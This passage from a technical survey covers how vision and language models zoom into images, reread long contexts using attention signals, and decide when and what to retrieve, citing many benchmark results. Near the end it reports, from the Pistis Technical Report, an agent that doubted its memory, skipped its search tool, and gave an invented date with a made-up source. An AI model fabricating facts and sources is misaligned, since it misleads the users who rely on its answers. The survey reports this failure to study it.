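|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 35.9 | 2.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 48.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with a zoom tool | 55.2 | 26.2 |
| ViRA-9B | 71.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-6-luna, maximum thinking | 73.0 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum thinking | 79.1 | 59.6 |
| ViRA-27B | 84.7 | 68.4 |

DeepEyes does about as well as a model that guesses the same answer every time. GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 do far better, but even with a zoom tool and at their highest thinking settings, they fail on at least one version in about 53% and 40% of the sets, respectively.

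ViRA-9B and ViRA-27B are agents that the researchers trained on similar sets. Their method changes the advantage that each attempt gets:

$$A_{v,i} = (1 + \lambda w_v)(c_{v,i} - \bar{c}_{v,-i})$$

Here *c* is 1 if attempt *i* at version *v* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c̄* is the average of the other attempts at the same version. The weight *w*ᵥ is the product of the agent's success rates on the other versions, and λ is 0.5. Suppose the agent always gets the smartphone right, gets the calculator right half the time, and gets the remote right in only one of four attempts. That one correct attempt has a weight of 1 × 0.5, and its advantage is 1.25 × (1 − 0), or 1.25. An agent that guesses "smartphone" every time gets an advantage of zero on every version, because all its attempts at a given version have the same result.

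Removing the weight made ViRA-9B worse at reading its crops but hardly affected how well it found the object. Its last crop covered the object on 88% of images without the weight and 87% with it. Accuracy on the two edited versions fell from 69% and 67% with the weight to about 63% and 62% without it.

The trained agent still rarely corrects a box that misses. It zooms on practically every image and averages 1.07 zooms per image, so it tries a second box on at most about 7% of them. Its last crop misses the object on 13% of images. It answers wrongly on 29%, so these misses account for less than half of its errors. In most of its errors, a crop had already covered the object (see the 78% figure given earlier).

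Sarch and colleagues found that most failures come from stopping too early, which may seem to contradict this. One reason for the difference is that *ViRA*'s questions state where the object is, while VisualProbe's leave the model to search among many distractors. The two descriptions can also apply to the same error, because a crop can cover an object without showing it clearly. ViRA-9B usually zooms once, with a large box regardless of the object's size. In unedited photos, with images limited to half a megapixel, this left the object only 24 pixels long in the agent's last view.

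The researchers shrank ViRA-9B's boxes to half their area. The smaller boxes covered the object on 78% of images instead of 95%, but where they did cover it, accuracy rose from 61% to 72%. So some errors that look like misreading come from not zooming in far enough.

Another version of the agent, trained with a standard method on the same data, zoomed in two or three times per image. At this resolution, it enlarged the object to 49 pixels and solved 55.6% of the sets of unedited photos, compared with 31.2% for ViRA-9B. It also used more than twice as many tokens. Its smaller boxes missed the object more often, and on the edited photos it did worse than ViRA-9B once images could be two megapixels or larger.

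## Reading again what is already in the context

Rereading a text gives the model no new words, so it can help only if the model processes the same words differently. This could help because a model may overlook a sentence that a person would find with a simple word search.

In most language models, a token can attend only to the tokens before it. When a document comes before the question, the model therefore processes the whole document without access to the question. If the document is repeated after the question, every token in the second copy can attend to the question.

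### Repeating everything

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025 by sending them the whole prompt twice. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened none. In a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from longer input alone.

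The benefit nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, so these models may already be rereading those parts.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question made no difference on three sets of reading questions. An extra copy of the question at the end can't change how the model has already processed the document.

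Repetition is also computationally demanding for long texts, since doubling the input roughly quadruples the attention computation. The alternative is to select the passages that matter, which requires a signal to identify them.

### Heads that copy from the text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that carry words from a long text into the answer. They hid a "needle", such as a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the model was writing a token from the needle and the head gave its highest attention weight to that same token in the needle. The retrieval score of head *h* is

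$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g*ₕ is the set that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it scored at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did, while 45% to 73% never copied anything. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made things up, for example recommending the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained newer models to prefer their normal answers to those they gave with these heads switched off. This improved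 the models' use of long texts.

The models made mistakes even with all heads working. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, an attention sink. When it answered from an irrelevant passage, the heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text. In that case, a program that repeated the most attended passage would show the model the same wrong text again.

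### Heads that match the question to the text

A head can also find a relevant passage without copying its words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much attention the question gives to the documents *D*\* marked as relevant:

$$\mathrm{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} A_h(i \to j)$$

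Here *A*ₕ(*i* → *j*) is the attention weight from question token *i* to document token *j*. If a question has two tokens, with 0.3 and 0.5 of their attention on the relevant document, the score is 0.4.

Seventy examples were enough to identify the query-focused heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 were also among the top 32 copying heads. Switching off the 32 query-focused heads caused near-complete failure on the needle test, a much larger drop than switching off the 32 copying heads caused.

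To rank passages, the program puts them all in one input with the question and averages each passage's score over 16 of these heads. It then subtracts the score the passage gets when the question is replaced with "N/A", which removes attention that doesn't depend on the question, as relative attention does for images. On BEIR, a collection of search tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.7 with this method and 48.5 with all its heads, while ordinary keyword search averaged 38.4. With the 70B model, ranking by attention scored 50.1, lower than the 51.9 from having the model write out the order in small batches.

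### Answering from the extract alone

The same ranking can also be used to shorten a long text. The program keeps the highest-ranked passages, and the model answers from those alone. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried this on LongMemEval, which asks about long chat histories, and CLIPPER, which asks a model to check claims against whole books. The table shows their results in per cent.

| Model | Test | Full text | Extract alone | Passages kept |
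|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | LongMemEval | 28.1 | 48.6 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CLIPPER | 25.2 | 24.4 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | CLIPPER | 63.9 | 74.1 | 5 |

On CLIPPER, the small model's extracts contained about 95% of the relevant passages, but its accuracy didn't improve because it couldn't use the evidence, whereas the larger model could. On LongMemEval, the ten passages the small model selected left out about 14% of the relevant ones, and a model that receives only the extract can't recover them.

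In *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025) avoid that risk by adding the extract to the full text. They hid statements such as "Nancy is 92" and "Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy" in a long text, then asked models for Quinn's age. The models often found the statement about Quinn but missed the one about Nancy, whom the question doesn't mention.

In Attrieval, the model first writes out its reasoning. A program then splits the text into clauses and averages the attention from the reasoning to the text over the last quarter of the layers. It discards clauses that draw attention at nearly every step, since these are probably attention sinks, and adds the ten highest-scoring remaining clauses to the prompt. The model then answers again.

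With texts of 32,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the age questions and similar puzzles from 14% to 57%. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B's average over several text lengths rose from 53% to 63%. But on HotpotQA, which also requires this, its average rose only from 70% to 71%, and Qwen2.5-3B's score fell by three points.

The puzzles may be unusually easy for this method because every hidden statement starts with the same odd phrase about "special magic messages". Llama-3.2-3B's average rose from 47% to 65% even when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with 150 random words and used the attention from those words.

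They also added the correct statements by hand at the end of the text, which is the closest equivalent here to a crop around the annotated answer. Accuracy recovered to about 85% of what it was without the long surrounding text. So a second look can supply something the first pass lacked (premise 2) even when the model has already received every word.

### Marking sentences where they stand

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, highlight sentences in place, much as *Seeing but Not Believing* highlights parts of an image. While the model generates the first token of its answer, a program records the attention to each sentence, averaged over the sentence's tokens and the later half of the layers. With *e*ᵢ as the score of sentence *s*ᵢ, it selects

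$$S = \{\, s_i : e_i \ge \alpha \max_j e_j \,\}$$

where α is 0.5. If three sentences score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, it keeps the first two. It puts written markers around them, tells the model that the markers show important evidence, and has it answer from the start.

On HotpotQA, SelfElicit raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match accuracy from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the entire text raised it to only 60.7%, so most of the gain comes from selecting which sentences to mark. Asking the model to copy out the evidence first reached 66.3% but took about six times as long as SelfElicit. In one example, the model had to name the South Australian city that a cricketer's home suburb belongs to. It first answered "Norwood", the suburb, then corrected this to "Adelaide" after SelfElicit marked the sentence giving Norwood's location.

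As with images, the later layers attended more to the evidence even when the answer was wrong. For Llama-3.1, the scores separated evidence sentences from others on HotpotQA with an AUROC of 0.91. Poor selection did surprisingly little harm. In a separate test, choosing sentences using attention from the first quarter of the layers, with an AUROC of only 0.59, scored 61.9%, compared with 64.9% for the later half. Early layers probably spread their attention more evenly, so the program may have marked much of the text, which is nearly harmless.

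### Shifting attention at every step

SelfElicit marks the text once, but a long answer may need a different sentence at each step. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this by giving a model a list of one-way connections between cities and asking for a four-step route. Each city has only one outgoing connection, so the model only has to find the right line at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on individual steps fell from nearly perfect to about 20%.

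The query-focused heads still ranked the right line in the top 5% at most of the steps examined, although attention to that line fell sharply. The ranking is not very precise for the longest lists, which have about 2,000 lines, because the top 5% includes about 100 of them.

DySCO counters the dilution by repeating four operations for every token it writes.

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention of the query-focused heads.
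2. It mixes this average with the one from the previous step, in a ratio of 60 to 40.
3. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
4. It adds log β to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, with β usually 2 or 2.5, then runs the whole model to write the next token.

This kind of boost worked slightly better than copying image tokens in the InCue experiments. With a β of 2.5, it raises a 10% share of a head's attention to about 22%.

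The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent on the route task and on LongBench v2, which has difficult questions about long real documents.

| Method | Routes, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, up to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 43.4 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 |
| DySCO with random heads | 20 | 47.0 |
| DySCO with tokens chosen only once | 23 | 47.5 |

On the route task, nearly all the gain depends on using the right heads and on updating the selection. The LongBench comparison is less certain, because Ye and colleagues used only 264 of its questions across all text lengths, so a four-point difference is at most about eleven questions. Even with DySCO, Qwen3-8B found only 2% of the routes at 32,000 tokens. DySCO also slowed writing by a factor of about 1.7 and slightly lowered accuracy on LongBench v2 when the model answered without reasoning.

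Boosting attention to some tokens necessarily takes it from others. *Inherited Heads* (2026) measured where the attention came from when a similar boost directed an audio language model to one segment of a recording. About 42% came from the prompt, 41% from an attention sink, and only 17% from the other segments. A boost may therefore weaken the model's attention to its instructions more than its attention to distractors.

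### When the signal moves or misleads

A fixed list of retrieval heads averages their behavior over many steps. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads copied from the needle at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads did so at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at some point. The sets of heads active at consecutive steps had an average overlap of 0.28, where 1 would mean identical sets. Switching off up to 20 of the heads active at each step reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.

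That last result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the heads that had just found the correct token. It still suggests that a method reading the same 16 heads throughout, as DySCO does on Qwen3-8B, may miss evidence that other heads have found. Lin and colleagues could predict the active heads fairly well from the model's final hidden state, so a program might be able to choose the heads again at each step.

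The problem is more serious when the signal selects a distractor. Suppose a misleading sentence gets 6% of the attention and the evidence gets 4%, and the program multiplies only the misleading sentence's weight by 2.5. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%, the misleading sentence's share rises to about 14% and the evidence's falls to 3.7%.

Such mistakes are unlikely to be random. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that the irrelevant passages that search systems rank highest are also the ones most likely to mislead a model. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models that got arithmetic problems wrong had given far more attention to irrelevant information than models that got them right. Neither study deliberately highlighted a distractor, so neither measured how much harm a highlight would add. *SelfElicit* doesn't measure this either, and its sentence on the share of highlights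 that fall on distractors has a placeholder instead of a number.

Deleting suspected distractors carries the opposite risk, because it could remove evidence. After picking out documents with retrieval heads, *CAFE* (2025) therefore steers attention towards them instead of deleting the rest.

### Text that the model can no longer reread

To save memory, many systems delete the cached keys and values of tokens that get little attention. For 120,000 tokens, this cache takes up about 33 GB in Qwen2.5-14B, more than the model itself. Once an entry is deleted, no later step can attend to it. *LazyEviction* (2025) shows that this matters within a single answer, because some tokens lose the model's attention during reasoning and regain it many steps later.

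Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KVzip*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a cache compressed for one question is reused for later ones. They tested SnapKV, which keeps the cache entries that the end of the prompt, usually the question, attends to. On SQuAD, which has several questions about each passage, SnapKV was accurate when it processed the passage again for every question, but its accuracy on later questions dropped significantly when it reused the cache compressed for the first. Across their tests with several questions per text, methods like SnapKV lost accuracy even when they removed only 10% of the cache.

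KVzip instead has the model repeat the whole text and keeps the entries that get the most attention during the repetition. Kim and colleagues used it to remove up to 70% of the cache with almost no loss, but according to *EchoPress* (2026), the compression takes about twice as long as the initial reading of the text. KVzip also performs poorly when memory is very limited. In *RestoreKV* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 38.2 on a test of long-text skills with 5% of the cache left, and 73.2 with the same amount of memory when a few of the entries were learned summaries made before the deletion. The deletion therefore probably lowered the score by at least 35 points. Another remedy, in *QEvict* (2026), is to store doubtful entries at low precision so that the program can bring them back into full use.

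### Finding the text and reading it correctly

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) separates two causes of error that these methods tend to treat as one. Gong tested 15 models, none newer than Qwen2.5, on the N-back task, in which the model reads a series of letters and decides whether each matches the letter *N* places earlier. A lure is a matching letter in the wrong place, such as three places back when *N* is two.

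When the models missed a real match, the heads most important for the task usually attended to the right letter (they attended elsewhere in 7% to 16% of cases). When the models mistook a lure for a match, a neighbouring position, typically the lure's, got more attention than the right one in 91% to 96% of cases. Premise 1, that the signal marks the evidence even when the answer is wrong, therefore holds for misses but not for false matches. Highlighting the most attended text could correct many of the misses, but on false matches it would usually highlight the lure.

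The models had the information they needed to reject the lures. In the two-back task, a simple classifier reading their internal vectors distinguished real matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely did. Attention alone doesn't show that the models had this information, because it is high wherever the letter matches.

Gong also found that sharpening the attention of the main heads raised sensitivity, a score that is 0 at chance, by a median of only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. These results are consistent with DySCO's gains from extra attention, because Gong's sequences had only 24 letters and the heads were already attending mostly to the right one. In a list of 1,000 connections, the right line gets very little attention to begin with, so a boost can help much more.

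A second reading therefore needs to supply different things depending on the length of the text and how much of it resembles the evidence. Extra weight helps with dilution, and removing competing text helps with interference, which may be one reason extracts alone worked so well on LongMemEval. But Gong's program needed the right letter to erase the others. A method that removes competing text without the answer depends on premise 1 and is most likely to go wrong when the text contains a good lure.

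## Using internal signals to decide when and what to retrieve again

When a fact is neither in the text nor in what the model learned in training, rereading can't supply it, so the system has to search. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation searches once, using the user's question, and gives the model the documents it finds. One search is often not enough. To answer "Who is the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*?", a system needs the director's name before it can look for the mother.

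Dynamic retrieval lets a model search again. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two decisions, when to search and what to search for. The model can make these decisions itself, or a program can make them by monitoring the model's state.

### FLARE: checking the next sentence

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, which works one sentence at a time. Most later methods build on it.

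1. The model drafts its next sentence.
2. A program checks the probability of every token in the draft. If none is below a threshold θ, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a query, fetches documents, and has the model write the sentence again with those documents in its input.

A draft of the next sentence makes a better search query than the previous sentence because it shows what the model is about to write. Jiang and colleagues tested both on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia, running a search for every sentence GPT-3.5 wrote. Exact-match accuracy was 48.8% with queries from the next sentence and 39.0% with queries from the previous one.

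But if the draft is wrong, searching for it may return misleading pages. For example, it might say "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. FLARE therefore deletes low-probability tokens from the query, or has a model write a question about the doubtful part, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Deleting these tokens raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%. Accuracy was 39.4% with a single search at the start and 28.2% with no search.

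On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, accuracy fell once more than half the sentences triggered a search.

### DRAGIN: attention for both decisions

FLARE treats every improbable token alike, even if the model is only hesitating between "big" and "large". DRAGIN, by Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, also considers how much each token matters to the text that follows. It scores token *i* as

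$$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i, \qquad a_{\max}(i) = \max_{j>i} A_{j,i}$$

*H*ᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at position *i*. *A*ⱼ,ᵢ is the attention weight from a later token *j* to token *i* in the last layer, so *a*_max is the most attention any later token gives token *i*. The filter *s*ᵢ is 0 for function words such as "the" and 1 for other words. A score above a threshold triggers a search. Because the score depends on later tokens, the model has to write past a token before the program can score it. The program then cuts the text back to the token that triggered the search.

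In an example from Su and colleagues, a model has to say how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The model names the arena correctly, then writes "The Androscoggin Bank Colisée has a seating capacity of 4,250." The table shows invented scores for part of that sentence, treating each word as one token.

| Token | Entropy | Largest later attention | Filter | Score |
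|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colisée | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| has | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| capacity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4,250 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

With a threshold of 1, only the number triggers a search. To build the query, the program ranks all the earlier tokens, including those in the question, by the attention that the uncertain token gives them:

$$Q_i = \text{the } n \text{ tokens } t_j \ (j < i) \text{ with the largest } A_{i,j}$$

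Suppose "4,250" gives 0.20 of its attention to "capacity", 0.15 to "seating", 0.12 to "Colisée", 0.08 to "Androscoggin", 0.06 to "Bank", 0.05 to "seat" and 0.01 to "Lewiston". If *n* is 6, the program keeps only the six words with the most attention, which excludes "Lewiston". It then puts them back in their original order, which gives the query DRAGIN actually used: "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity". The query could not include the doubtful number, because only earlier words are eligible. The search found a Wikipedia passage listing 3,677 seats, and the model corrected its answer.

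FLARE failed on this question. Its trigger fired on the first sentence, and it deleted the low-probability words "Lewiston", "Androscoggin" and "Bank" from the query, although they were correct and necessary for the search.

The results below show exact-match accuracy, in per cent, for Llama-2-13B. They are of historical interest, since the model dates from 2023. IIRC, like HotpotQA, contains questions that require combining several facts.

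| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.7 | 22.3 | 65.0 | 16.8 |
| One search at the start | 24.5 | 26.3 | 65.4 | 19.6 |
| Search after every sentence | 27.0 | 26.7 | 65.5 | 17.1 |
| FLARE | 22.4 | 18.0 | 65.5 | 13.8 |
| DRAGIN | 30.4 | 31.4 | 68.9 | 18.5 |

On HotpotQA, DRAGIN's gain came from its queries. When Su and colleagues kept its trigger but searched with the last sentence, accuracy was 25.5%, slightly below the 26.7% for searching with the last sentence every time. Using attention to choose the query words raised accuracy to 31.4%. On IIRC, the attention-based query made no difference, and the trigger helped a little with Llama-2 and a lot with Vicuna-13B (19.6% against 10.3% for searching after every sentence). Attention can therefore be a good guide to what to search for, but its value for deciding when to search varies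 more.

### Hidden states and entropy trends

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty from the model's hidden states. The model writes 20 versions of its next step from the same input, and SeaKR takes a middle-layer vector from the end of each. It puts the similarities between these vectors in a table, called a Gram matrix, and computes the determinant, which grows as the vectors diverge. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity *c*, the determinant is 1 − *c*², or 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 1 at a similarity of 0. A high value triggers a search. SeaKR then tries three of the passages found and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain. This is risky because a passage that agrees with the model's mistake could reduce uncertainty more than one that corrects it. With Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA, SeaKR scored 39.7 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right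 answer, against 34.2 for DRAGIN. Yao and colleagues found that SeaKR's ways of using the retrieved passages contributed more than its choice of when to search.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, argue that triggers based on a single token often fire too late. Their method, ETC, follows how quickly the entropy is changing:

$$\Delta^2 H_i = H_{i+2} - 2H_{i+1} + H_i$$

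Entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2 give 0.8, because the increase grows from 0.1 to 0.9. ETC smooths this value and searches if its size, ignoring the sign, passes a threshold, so a sudden fall in entropy can also trigger a search. It then builds the query as DRAGIN does. Experts who checked 100 examples judged that 33% of DRAGIN's searches came after the model had already written something wrong, compared with 22% of ETC's. With Llama-2-7B, ETC averaged 34.4 over four sets of questions and DRAGIN averaged 30.7. A simpler version of ETC that used only the difference between neighbouring entropies averaged 34.1, so the choice between these two formulas made little difference.

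The same experts classified 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's as redundant. Li and colleagues define a redundant search as one the model didn't need in order to answer correctly. These percentages are hard to reconcile with that definition, because in their results no model exactly matched more than 18% of the answers in this set without searching. The label more likely covers searches that didn't improve the answer, including those that left it wrong.

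### Confident mistakes

Like the confidence rules for zooming, FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR and ETC miss errors made with high confidence. If a later word triggers a search, the query may already contain the error.

Both happened in an example from *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which a model was asked about the director of *Polish-Russian War*. The model wrote that Igor Maslennikov directed the film and that his mother was Natalia Maslennikova. The actual director is Xawery Żuławski. DRAGIN rated the wrong director as low in uncertainty and searched only at "Natalia", with the query "Igor Maslennikov mother", so even a perfect search engine would have looked up the wrong family. The model kept its answer, which makes this a case of entrenchment. FLARE's query also contained the wrong director, because FLARE deletes only low-confidence words and the model was confident in the name.

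According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard measures of uncertainty may not rise when the retrieved evidence conflicts with the model's answer, so even a search that finds the right evidence may not set off a warning.

### Counting instead of asking the model

Min and colleagues propose QuCo-RAG, which uses counts from the model's training text in place of the model's internal signals. They tested it mainly on OLMo-2, a family of models whose training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens is public. QuCo-RAG makes two checks.

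Before the model writes anything, a program counts how often the names in the question occur in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches with the question itself. Then, after each sentence, a small model extracts claims as a head *h*, a relation and a tail *t*, such as "Xawery Żuławski", "mother" and "Anna Żuławski". The program counts the passages ω of about 1,000 tokens in which both names appear:

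$$\mathrm{cooc}(h,t) = |\{\omega : h \in \omega \text{ and } t \in \omega\}|$$

If the count is zero for any claim, the program searches for the head and relation, then has the model rewrite the sentence. In the film example, the title is rare, so the initial search found the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then invented "Anna Żuławski" as his mother. The two names never occur together in the corpus, so the program searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found the correct name, Małgorzata Braunek. Because the query leaves out the suspect name, the program doesn't search for text that supports the mistake.

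The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 7B, HotpotQA | 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 32B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.1 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 22.0 |
| One search at the start | 23.7 | 29.7 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| FLARE | 22.9 | 20.3 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DRAGIN | 22.8 | 17.5 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| ETC | 23.4 | 25.1 | 36.0 | 30.8 |
| SeaKR | 25.3 | 24.8 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
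| QuCo-RAG | 32.7 | 35.3 | 46.8 | 41.6 |

DRAGIN did best on HotpotQA in its own tests, but in these tests it scored lower on that dataset than the model did without searching. Searching once beat most of the methods that use internal signals. Those signals also helped least where searching should help most, on questions about names that never appeared in the corpus. On 180 such questions, the 7B model scored 12.8% without searching, 12.2% with DRAGIN and 22.8% with QuCo-RAG.

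These comparisons don't isolate the value of the counts, because QuCo-RAG also writes different queries and, with the 7B model, searched more often than DRAGIN (4.5 times per HotpotQA question against 3.2). The check on rare names gives better evidence that the counts help to decide when to search, because it searches with the original question, just as the single-search method does. Used alone, it scored 27.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA with 0.76 searches per question, compared with 23.7% for always searching once.

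The counts also worked for models whose training data is undisclosed, because large training corpora overlap. QuCo-RAG raised GPT-5-chat's score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 50.1% to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for a single search.

QuCo-RAG's main weakness is that two names can occur together for reasons other than the claimed relation. "Joe Biden" and "University of Pennsylvania" almost certainly do, so QuCo-RAG would probably miss the error in FLARE's example. When Min and colleagues examined false sentences in wrong answers, they found that the check after each sentence had caught only about half of them. In 59% to 68% of the misses, the names did occur together but the stated relation was wrong. Adding a search of the corpus for the whole claim as a phrase raised detection to roughly 80% and accuracy by a little over two points, but required 39% to 51% more searches. The method can't check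 events more recent than its corpus, and running it locally takes an index of about 28 terabytes.

### Elaborate triggers against simple rules

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested whether complex retrieval triggers work well enough to justify their complexity. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they compared eight published methods with 27 general measures of uncertainty on six sets of 500 questions. One of the simplest measures is the average entropy of the tokens in a first answer. If it is high, the system searches once and answers again.

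The table shows their average results over three sets of single-fact questions and three sets that require several facts. A response counts as right if it contains the correct answer. IRCoT, a method from 2022, searches after each reasoning step until the model reaches an answer, without measuring uncertainty.

| Method | Single fact: accuracy (%) | Searches | Several facts: accuracy (%) | Searches |
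|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9 | 0 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3 | 1 | 29.5 | 1 |
| Average entropy | 48.7 | 0.7 | 29.6 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 44.5 | 1.8 | 29.5 | 3.3 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1 | 2.1 | 34.0 | 2.9 |
| IRCoT | 45.1 | 2.7 | 34.3 | 4.0 |

On questions about single facts, average entropy did as well as DRAGIN with a third of the searches. It also beat always searching, because some searches make answers worse. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, always searching lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%, while the entropy rule raised it to 65.0%. These results somewhat favor the entropy rule, because the researchers trained classifiers to set its cut-off and reported the best one for each dataset.

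On questions that need several facts, DRAGIN leads the entropy rule by more than four points on average, so the averages don't really support Moskvoretskii and colleagues' description of the simple measures as comparable to the complex methods. But IRCoT does just as well as DRAGIN, so the advantage seems to come from searching repeatedly rather than from detecting uncertainty. With its trigger, DRAGIN makes about a quarter fewer searches than IRCoT, but it runs the model more often (5.7 times per question against 4.0).

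The researchers also measured how well each signal predicted whether the model could answer without searching. DRAGIN's AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58, close to chance, while average entropy's was between 0.62 and 0.74. SeaKR's was 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA, worse than chance. These results give only weak support to premise 3, that the model can tell when it needs another look, and the more elaborate signals don't reliably improve on plain entropy.

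Searching too often can also reduce accuracy. In the QuCo-RAG tests, searching after every sentence lowered the 7B model's HotpotQA accuracy from 22.6% to 14.5%. For systems that need to limit searches, a simple uncertainty threshold may be a reasonable compromise. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) reports that raising the threshold reduced searching with very little loss of accuracy.

### Search agents that write their own queries

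Current search agents generally decide when to search and write the query in words, much as visual search agents write coordinates. Jiang and colleagues tried this in 2023 by showing GPT-3.5 examples of text containing search commands. That version scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for their version that used token probabilities. They couldn't train GPT-3.5 to write better queries, but later developers trained their own models to search. Search-R1, for instance, learned through reinforcement learning when to search, and *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports that it improved on standard retrieval by 41%.

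In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), the agent begins each step by writing what it knows and what it still needs to find out. It then either writes a query and draws a conclusion from the results, or writes a conclusion straight away. To judge these choices, the researchers convert uncertainty into an estimate of how often conclusions with that much uncertainty are right. They then compare the estimate for the evidence the agent found with the estimate for different evidence under the same query. A search scores well only if its results made the conclusion more reliable. Similarly, Chen and colleagues replayed visual searches and compared each extra look with an immediate answer.

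A written query can include words that appear nowhere in the context, which DRAGIN's can't. It also works through commercial services that don't reveal attention weights. DRAGIN needs those weights, which Su and colleagues list as a main limitation. Few search agents now seem to read attention weights. One exception is the design in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which triggers a search using three signals: disagreement in meaning among ten sampled continuations, the entropy of attention over the context, and contradictions flagged by a classifier.

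One drawback of leaving the decision to the model is that it can express doubt and still not search. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had a search tool and was asked about a recent fact. In its reasoning, it decided against using the tool, listed possible dates from memory while stating that it was unsure, and then gave an invented date with a made-up source. A program like FLARE might have searched at that point, since low probabilities trigger its searches whatever the model decides.

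## How search agents hold on to an early wrong answer

A search agent can hold on to a wrong answer even though any later search could turn up a document that contradicts it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho, and the clues included a population growth rate and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. An agent running on GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted every other clue to fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal after 38 searches. Another agent, running on Kimi K2.6, checked one candidate state after another and reached Idaho in 37 searches.

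Contrary evidence can fail to correct an agent at three stages. The agent's queries may never retrieve it, the agent may see it in a list of results but not open it, or the agent may open it and still give the wrong answer. Better queries help only at the first stage.

### How common it is

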